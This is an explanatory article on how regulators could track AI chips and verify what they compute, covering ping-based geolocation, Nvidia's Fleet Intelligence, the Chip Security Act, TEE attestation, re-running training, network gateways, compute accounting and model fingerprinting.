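In October 2026 the security firm Lava used internet addresses to find 4,724 Nvidia graphics processors apparently in China, including 32 of the restricted B300 model. Their operators had left monitoring pages open to anyone. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* quotes Lava's warning that such a location "is not definitive", because traffic can pass through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. Conversely, a smuggler could give a chip in China a Malaysian address. Lava's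 method works best when operators don't know that anyone is looking, but owners who have to report their chips' locations by law will know.

### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellites, network-based methods and pings. CSET judged each method by whether its results are verifiable and accurate, whether it is secure against cheating, and whether an agency can repeat it.

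Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that all the other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is plausible because pinging another chip costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. Running many scenarios can show that the result doesn't depend on one particular guess, such as the cost of a landmark, but the result could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption.

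A late reply to a ping is also weaker evidence than an empty rack found during an inspection, so CSET recommends following up with inspections when pings produce a lead. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

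Avellar notes that timing methods reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The servers in the Supermicro-linked case may never have run at the declared site. An agency could set a deadline for the first reply, such as 60 days after delivery, but a smuggler could still use that time to move the chips.

Chips also stop replying for innocent reasons such as repairs, faulty cables and power cuts. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which smugglers have taken 5,000, and that in any month 1 per cent of the rest don't reply. The agency would get no reply from 5,000 smuggled chips and 9,950 legitimate ones, so only about a third of the chips it investigated would be smuggled. It could do better by looking for batches of chips that stop replying together, because smugglers tend to ship hundreds of servers at once, while repairs affect isolated servers.

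Finally, a Chinese company can rent a chip in Johor over the internet. The chip would pass every ping test, because it is where its owner says it is. The BIS rule of November 2026 covers such rentals, but checking compliance requires customer records.

CSET also recommends that one body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A corrupt landmark operator could report a quick reply from a chip that never answered.

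### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already provides software that does some of this. Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data centre chips, became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a small program on each server, and the program sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud. The service is mainly meant to help operators find overheating, failing or idle chips. Nvidia published the program's source code so that outsiders can see what it collects.

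The measurements include power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each chip is. The service also checks that a chip runs approved firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the service does this with Nvidia's root certificates and a list of reference values for each firmware version.

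The service estimates a chip's location from network delay. Before the release, an Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* said the software would use delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which relays an account from The Register, adds that the hardware signs the measurements, including the delay, with credentials built into the chip at manufacture.

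How well the signature protects against forgery depends on what measures the delay. If Nvidia's server sends a new random number and times the signed reply, the limit of 100r applies. If a program on the customer's machine measures the delay and the chip only signs the figure, the customer could change the figure before the chip signs it. The chip would then put a genuine signature on a false measurement, which is a form of spoofing. Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how it will verify locations in audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

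TecnoAndroid also reports that the service collects data from three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin) but supports attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and configuration, only on the last two. Hopper includes the H100 and the H200, so the service gives weaker assurance for the H200s that BIS may now license for China.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 processors by the end of November 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000. The service was also voluntary for most customers, so an operator with something to hide could decline to use it, as Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

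In November, Nvidia reportedly began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official partners, which would give them preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. Its press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, says that the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

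The announcement gave no starting date. Nvidia also hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or punish companies that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can probably apply the most pressure through its supply of future chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped it get approval for chips. This pressure works on companies that plan to keep buying, but it has little effect on a shell company set up to make one large purchase and disappear, or on a buyer that isn't a neocloud.

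Nvidia also has the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid, because it sells the chips and runs the servers that check them. When Lava published its findings in October, an Nvidia spokesperson said they showed "smuggling is a nonfactor", The Vanguard USA reports.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's requirement, which the company can change at will, with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, it covers products in the export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also requires chip makers to report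 credible information about diversion and directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the central passage of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already abroad therefore comes under the rule only when it changes place or owner. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, which gives the department some room to accept weak mechanisms.

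The bill allows methods other than pings. A mechanism can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition expressly includes "periodic on-site audits". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, attestations by the company and pings as the options. Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose among them. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies could choose their own method, while Rehman says the Commerce Department would choose. The quoted text puts the duty on the department, which could presumably prescribe one method or leave the choice open. CSET recommends leaving it open for a trial period, then letting BIS mandate the best methods.

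Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits. The allegations in the Supermicro-linked case illustrate why this is a good objection. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait for the requirement. If the act passed in December 2026, the department could take until December 2027 to impose it.

In early December, Eastland reported that the bill had changed little on its way into the annual defence package, whose final text was due within days. The bill isn't yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

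### Feasibility, cost and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

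Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's product, which estimates location from network delays, is better evidence. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers, doesn't think the necessary update would be much work. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". "Infeasible" therefore seems too strong. "Untested" is fairer, because a service for willing customers provides little evidence of how well a location check would work on owners who are trying to cheat it.

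Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest US companies would bear most of the burden, including dealing with false alarms, while smugglers would keep using front companies. False alarms could indeed create a lot of work, as the million-chip example suggests. But front companies would become less useful. At present, a front company mainly has to supply convincing documents and, if an inspector comes, convincing boxes. If the chips were pinged regularly, it would also have to keep them near the declared site, extract their keys, or explain why hundreds of them had stopped responding.

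A different objection is that the checks would make the chips less secure. CSET considered three places to put the signing function. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, and new hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold, so CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that using firmware would defeat the purpose of the trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the machine's operator, by opening a network path into the most protected part of the chip.

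That conclusion goes too far, because these environments already produce signed attestations for people outside the machine, and a signed reply to a ping could leave by the same route. But new firmware can contain bugs, and a bug in this function would affect every chip that received the update. R Street is also right to worry about the landmarks. CSET's plans call for between 39 and 500 of them. An attacker could flood them with traffic so that replies arrive late or not at all, and a smuggler could blame the outage when his chips fail the check. Independent landmarks in several places would help, as would repeating the check after the outage.

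Foreign buyers also worry that a chip that reports to an American server might accept commands from one. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having built, according to TRT World. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill's text can't be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Jacobs points out that Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip either.

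The bill's clause limits what the act itself requires, but a later law could go further. IAPS lists "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, as one measure regulators could take. A buyer in Malaysia may therefore accept location checks today and still fear what Congress will add later.

How much a location check reveals depends on its design. A ping shows that a chip is running and roughly how far it is from a landmark, but nothing about its owner's data or models. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia a record of how heavily each chip is used, from which Nvidia could estimate how much business a cloud company is doing. A system that used only pings and was run by an independent operator would reveal less about honest customers than the software that Nvidia now requires many of them to install.

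## Proving what a chip has computed

A chip can prove its identity with its device key and its rough location with a ping, and still be doing something its licence forbids. Suppose a cloud company in Johor gets 10,000 H100s on condition that it uses them only to run existing models, not to train large new ones. The chips would sign and reply in the same way whether or not the company met this condition.

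Breaking it wouldn't take long. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. The 10,000 chips would need:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

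Regulators currently learn such totals from the developers themselves. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. The verifier has to confirm that the developer did the work it declared and that the rules allow that work. The verifier also has to confirm that the developer did no other large-scale work on registered or hidden chips.

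### Measuring software as it loads

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator, can report what software it has loaded. The processor computes a hash of the software, called a measurement, before running it. Several pieces of software usually load in turn, and the processor combines their hashes into one value.

The toy rule from the certificate log shows how this works. It multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new hash and takes the remainder after division by 97. In this example, the firmware has the hash 12, the operating system 45 and the program 7.

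12 × 10 + 45 = 165, remainder 68  
68 × 10 + 7 = 687, remainder 8

The measurement is 8. If the operator loaded a modified operating system with the hash 46, the measurement would be 18.

The processor then signs the measurement with a key the operator can't read. As in a passport check, the signature also covers a fresh random number from the verifier.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier checks an attestation. The verifier's software extracts the measurement from the attestation, whose format varies by chip maker. It checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to the maker's root key, much as a browser does for a website. It compares the measurement with a list of approved values, which in this example contains 8. Finally, it signs its own verdict, which a regulator can rely on without repeating the checks.

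The verifier's software is also a target, because it has to read files that come from the party being checked. In current systems, a bug in the code for one maker's format can corrupt the verdicts on every other maker's chips. TrustMee keeps such a bug from spreading by running each maker's code in a sandbox. It also puts the hash of that code into the verdict, so the regulator can see which version checked the evidence.

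A correct measurement shows which program started but not whether it is harmless. If the approved program runs any script a customer uploads, the measurement is the same for a script that answers questions and one that trains a huge model. The regulator would have to approve a program that restricts or records its own use. Baker and colleagues describe a system that keeps such a record, in which the chip signs a certificate for each piece of work, stating for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. The developer could withhold an embarrassing certificate, so the chip would also need permanent system software that never lets a job run without one. The software would have to recognise model weights and data even when the developer had disguised them, and nobody has yet shown how to do that reliably.

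### The processor and the accelerator together

An accelerator such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) can't by itself prove what was computed in the whole job. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's protection works only with a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The main processor holds the program and data before the GPU receives them, so anyone who took control of the TEE could give the GPU different work.

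As the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware. It then agrees on secret keys with the protected software on the main processor, and the two use these keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. The verifier must accept two attestations, one from the main processor and one from the GPU. The GPU's attestation can be traced back to its device key.

Outsiders can inspect only part of this system. Gu and colleagues pieced together how it works from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, using a single H100. Nvidia said in a talk that the attestation comes from one security processor inside the GPU, but its patents identify a different one. A government that has to trust a rival's chips would want to know details like this, even if the choice of processor makes no difference to security when both are sound.

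Until recently, the protection covered only one GPU at a time. In April 2026, Ansari gave this as the main reason TEEs couldn't yet attest to large training runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since tested eight B200s in one server. They ran each job on the same hardware with and without the protection.

With good settings, protection reduced the rate at which the chips processed users' requests by about 1 to 3 per cent, but with standard software the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent. Protection reduced training speed on all eight chips by about 10 to 13 per cent, which would add three or four days to a 30-day run.

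The calculations ran at full speed, and nearly all the delay came from encrypted communication. Each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 commands for every step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one, protection added only 4 per cent to the time. Bundling doesn't help as much in training, where the GPUs have to encrypt the results they constantly exchange.

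Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of protection, so an independent replication would be useful. They also assumed the protection was secure and did not measure traffic between servers. A training run on thousands of chips depends on that traffic, so the protection could slow it by a different amount.

### When the owner is the party being checked

According to SecurityWeek, academics found in 2025 that they could extract a server's attestation keys if they had physical access to it. Someone with such keys can obtain attestations that pass verification even though the protection is absent. The finding applied to Intel and AMD processors and, through them, to Nvidia GPUs.

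Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a fault in its product. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does the same for a different physical attack. AMD has made at least one exception, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against an attack that it also places outside the threats SEV-SNP should withstand.

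This position makes sense for the customers these products were designed for. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. It relies on the cloud company's guards and locked doors to keep anyone from taking the servers apart, and a failure there could damage the company's reputation.

Under a rule on AI, the owner of the servers may be the party being checked. That owner controls physical access to the machines for years, employs the guards, and gains from a false attestation. An owner who extracts a key can use it until someone finds out and revokes it. The owner can also switch the protection off, because TEEs don't guarantee that a machine stays available. A regulator would therefore need a rule for machines that stop attesting, just as it needs one for chips that stop answering pings.

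Chipmakers can't always fix a weakness after a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Makers can fix many such flaws with updates, but the number suggests that a determined owner could expect to find more.

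### Guards, enclosures and shared hardware

One answer is to prevent the owner from working on the machines unobserved. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, and tamper-protected cameras could watch the servers between visits. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it can't provide continuous monitoring. These measures also wouldn't stop every false attestation. According to Tom's Hardware, a flaw in AMD's processors, disclosed in a 2026 paper, could let attackers forge them without physical access.

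An enclosure around the server could reduce the need for guards. A tamper-evident enclosure works like a seal, so inspectors must return to check it. A tamper-proof enclosure must prevent tampering, which is much harder. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI rules, by analogy with nuclear inspections, which aim to detect violations rather than make them impossible.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclosure that contains the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this processor, which could then sign statements, for example that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of operations. If someone tried to break in, the device would erase its secret keys, and its owner or a regulator could also have it destroy the chip.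 Nobody sells such a device yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

Baker and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival governments can examine it. Because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, they also suggest that both sides watch the manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. These checks are more practical for a small, simple monitoring device than for an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

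Ansari says that both TEE attestation for AI rules and the guarantee processor still require research and development. He cites an estimate that functions built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started in earnest at the end of 2026, such chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

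### Re-running part of the training

A verifier that doesn't trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the work itself. Training consists of many small steps, each of which passes some data through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. Developers save the weights from time to time as checkpoints, mainly so they can resume after a breakdown. These checkpoints divide a long run into segments that a verifier can test separately.

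The developer first commits to its records by handing over hashes of the checkpoints, the data and the training program. The verifier then chooses random segments of the training run. For each one, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer can't tailor the files to the verifier's choice, because altered files would no longer match the hashes.

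A model with only one weight shows the principle. Say that each training step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards a data value. The first checkpoint is 2 and the recorded data are 5, 4 and 6:

2 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 2.3  
2.3 + 0.1 × (4 − 2.3) = 2.47  
2.47 + 0.1 × (6 − 2.47) = 2.823

If the next checkpoint is 2.823, the segment passes. If the developer had secretly trained on an 8 instead of the 4, the checkpoint would be 3.183 and the segment would fail.

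The match is rarely exact, because computers round their results. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that may change from run to run, so an honest repetition might produce a slightly different result, such as 2.8231.

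The verifier has to accept small differences, say up to 0.001, because a tighter limit would fail honest developers. Raising the limit would give dishonest developers more room to cheat. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Using a different type of chip adds further differences, so the verifier should use the same type as the developer.

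The verifier doesn't have to repeat much of the computation. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 59 random checks will expose at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. For a run of 10,000 segments, these checks take about 0.6 per cent of the original computing power. But if only one segment is false, they have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. A developer could exploit this by joining records of different runs, so the verifier also needs to test every segment in ways that take little computing power, such as checking whether the weights jump suddenly.

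Re-running requires the weights and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply, secure and operate the computers, while the developer would guard the room around them and control what leaves it. Ideally, only a pass or fail verdict would leave. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

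Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers later produced false records that passed its checks. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to regulation by proposing that chips save hashes of the weights during training. Later that year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed further tests for false records.

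One of these tests uses a verifiable random process, rather than the developer's choice, to set the starting weights and the order of the data. This defeats any false record that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of data. Another relies on the tendency of a model to do slightly better on data it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the developer says it used last, the record is suspect.

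Baker and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had tested these defences only to a limited extent, and warn that the defences are rules of thumb that may fail against a new kind of false record. The random order is also incompatible with some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during training. The training program comes from the developer and may not do what it seems to do, so the verifier would have to examine it first, for example by checking that it changes the weights only in the way normal training does. In April 2026 Ansari still classed re-running as a subject for research.

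Repeating inference, the use of a finished model, is easier than repeating training. The verifier gives the declared model a sample of the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove most of the random variation in the answers at low cost.

A successful re-run confirms that the declared training produced the declared model, but the same chips may have trained a second model at night.

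### Recording the network

A developer that secretly trains a second model will probably want to take it out of the data centre or sell access to it, and both require data to leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every line between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data.

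Months later, the verifier might pick the hash of one conversation with a chatbot. The developer sends the stored conversation to a secure facility, where a computer confirms that the conversation matches the hash, puts the same question to the declared model and checks that the answer is the same. If the original answer came from an undeclared model, the two answers should differ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer who misreports one record in a thousand.

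Two rival governments may not be able to agree on a processor to compute the hashes. In a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacture, Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues cite this survey, and their design therefore lets each side use its own processors and watch the other's.

The hashes travel to the verifier as light in an optical fibre. A splitter, a simple optical part without any software, diverts some of the light to the developer, who can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. A second splitter lets the verifier's hashing device check that the developer's equipment, which controls the timing of the signal, hasn't changed any hashes on the way.

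Internet connections also need random numbers for security. Either side could hide a message in these numbers if it picked them alone, so the developer and the verifier pick them together. Each commits to a binary number before seeing the other's, which prevents either from steering the result. They then reveal their numbers and combine them into one that has a 1 wherever the two differ. If the developer chose 0110 and the verifier 1011, the connection uses 1101. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule so that nobody can encode messages in the pauses.

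Nobody has built the gateway yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have run similar filters at that speed on network hardware, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

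The most serious leak they identify is in the answers of the declared model. Since the replay has to tolerate small numerical differences, a dishonest developer could hide information in them, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that makes:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At this rate, a developer could leak a secretly trained model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in 2.3 days. This assumes the worst case, in which all the chips are busy and the developer controls every answer, but it is still far faster than the other leaks. By the same paper's estimate, a developer could leak only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. That is enough for a short message, but the terabyte would take more than 20 million years.

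The leak through the answers would close if replays matched the original exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already repeatable to the last bit with the same chips, software and batch of requests. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results however the operator groups the requests, apparently with little loss of speed. A rule could require developers to use such software and log their settings.

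The gateway can make the results of secret computation hard to take out of the data centre, but it can't prevent the computation itself. It also works only if there is no other way out, which inspectors would have to establish separately. Baker and colleagues suggest putting recorders between the servers as well. Chips exchange large amounts of data when they train a model together, so a sample of this traffic could show training that the developer never declared.

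### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting is a simpler way to look for undeclared work. The verifier calculates how much work the registered chips could have done and subtracts the work the developer can account for. A large remainder means the chips may have done something else.

Say that the register lists 1,000 H100s at a site. Over 30 days, they provide 1,000 × 720 = 720,000 chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 5.76 × 10²³ operations. At its peak, an H100 can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, and the verifier assumes that the developer used 40 per cent of this. The run then accounts for:

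5.76 × 10²³ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 400,000 chip-hours.

The developer also declares 1.44 × 10²³ operations for answering customers' questions. Chips often work less efficiently on this task, so the verifier assumes 20 per cent efficiency, which gives 200,000 chip-hours. Power meters show that the chips were idle or switched off for another 50,000.

| Entry | Source of the figure | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
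| Capacity of 1,000 chips over 30 days | Register | 720,000 |
| Declared training | Declaration, tested by re-running | 400,000 |
| Declared inference | Declaration, tested by re-running | 200,000 |
| Idle or switched off | Power meters | 50,000 |
| Unaccounted for | Remainder | 70,000 |

The 70,000 missing chip-hours are about a tenth of the total. At 40 per cent of peak performance, that is enough time for 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator who cares only about the largest models could ignore the missing hours. But at a site with 100,000 chips, the same share would be 7 million chip-hours, just enough to reach the threshold.

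The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the developer had really run its training at 50 per cent of peak, the job would have taken only 320,000 chip-hours, leaving another 80,000 for secret work. The verifier could assume 50 per cent to be safe, but then an honest developer who reached only 40 per cent would have 80,000 chip-hours that it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high but achievable efficiency and help honest developers reach it. Some developers may be reluctant to accept this help because they would have to discuss their methods with an inspector.

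Power meters can provide additional evidence, because training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns. Converting power into a number of operations is less reliable, because the relationship depends on the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed, its cooling and the time of day. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent between day and night. A developer could also hide other computation by overstating its declared work, so the verifier has to check for duplicated or needless calculations when it re-runs samples.

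### The cluster nobody declared

Compute accounting starts from the register, so it can't detect unregistered chips. Suppose the developer in the example has another 1,000 H100s, all unregistered, in a rented warehouse. The developer could train whatever it liked on them while the accounts for the registered site balanced to the last chip-hour, every attestation was genuine and every re-run matched. This would take no skill in cryptography.

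There may be many such chips. It could take 10,000 H100s 29 days to reach the EU's threshold, and that is about 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled to China through 2025.

Better accounting at registered sites wouldn't reduce this risk, because a careful cheat chooses the method with the lowest chance of detection. If the verifier would catch 95 per cent of secret training runs on registered chips but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a careful cheat would use a hidden cluster and have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

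The best defence is to register chips at the factory and check random samples of them until their owners scrap them, as Baker and colleagues suggest. That would work for new chips, but a verifier would need other evidence to find the millions already sold. A large cluster uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect from above, though Ansari notes that a verifier can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone.

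People may be a better source of information. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that suppliers may also know about an undeclared data centre. They suggest offering rewards and asylum to anyone who reports one. Developers would have to send many of their staff to private interviews with the verifier, so that nobody could tell who had talked. It is unclear how well this would work against a government that picked only loyal staff and told each of them as little as possible.

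## Recognising registered model weights

A model trained in secret, whether on declared or hidden chips, may later turn up online or on a seized server. If a government sets up a register of models, an investigator can compare the model's weights with the entries, which could show whether it is a registered model, a modified copy of one, or something new. Developers need the same comparison when they suspect a competitor of copying their work.

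### An exact match or none

The simplest register entry for a model is the hash of its weight file. If an investigator's file has the same SHA-256 hash as version 3 in the register, it is bit-for-bit identical to version 3. Computing the hash takes minutes even for a large model, and publishing it reveals nothing about the weights.

If the hashes don't match, the investigator learns only that the files differ somewhere. The model could be unrelated to version 3, or it could be version 3 with a single weight changed. Many changes are innocent. People who run models often round the weights, which engineers call quantisation, so that the model fits on cheaper chips. Suppose that one small part of a model multiplies three inputs by the weights 0.731, −0.248 and 0.502 and adds the results. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the original weights give:

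0.731 × 1 − 0.248 × 2 + 0.502 × 3 = 1.741

Weights rounded to one decimal place give:

0.7 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.8

The two results differ by about 3 per cent, but the hashes of the two files are unrelated. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. A developer could register each variant it releases, but not the variants that other people make.

### Signed manifests

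A released model usually consists of many files, including the weights in several pieces, settings, and a table for turning text into numbers. Someone could change the model's behaviour by editing only the settings. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, therefore publishes a model-signing specification that covers all the files. The developer's software hashes every file, writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights.

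A user who downloads the model checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If a file has changed, the user can see which one.

Developers can sign model weights with their own key, with a certificate from an issuer, or through a free service called Sigstore. Sigstore confirms a developer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The developer has no long-lived key for a thief to steal. It can also search the log for signatures made in its name, much as Google searches public logs for website certificates issued in its name.

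OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. Nvidia, which helped develop it, began signing the models in its online catalogue that year. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature does not indicate fraud.

A valid signature doesn't prove authorship either. Anyone who downloads a model can discard the developer's signature and sign the same files in their own name. Because the manifest is made of hashes, it also can't identify a modified copy. Identifying one requires a measurement that changes only slightly when the weights do.

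### Fingerprints measured from the weights

Such a measurement is called a model fingerprint. It has to survive quantisation and other common modifications, including fine-tuning (brief further training on new data), pruning (removing weights that matter little) and merging (combining the weights of several models, often by averaging them). It must also differ between models that different developers trained separately.

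*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) derives a model's fingerprint from its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the model as it processes a text. Comparing these weights one by one wouldn't be reliable, because someone who copies the model can rearrange them without affecting its answers. Zhang and colleagues instead compute quantities that such a rearrangement leaves unchanged. These include the singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions.

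A table with two rows shows the idea. If the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the table stretches one direction threefold and leaves the other as it is, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the rows doesn't change them. Suppose that fine-tuning then turns the 3 into 3.05 and the 1 into 0.98, while an unrelated model has the singular values 2.2 and 1.7. The verifier adds up the differences:

Distance to the fine-tuned copy: 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07  
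Distance to the unrelated model: 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5

The copy is much closer because a mathematical theorem guarantees that no singular value moves by more than the overall size of the change to the table.

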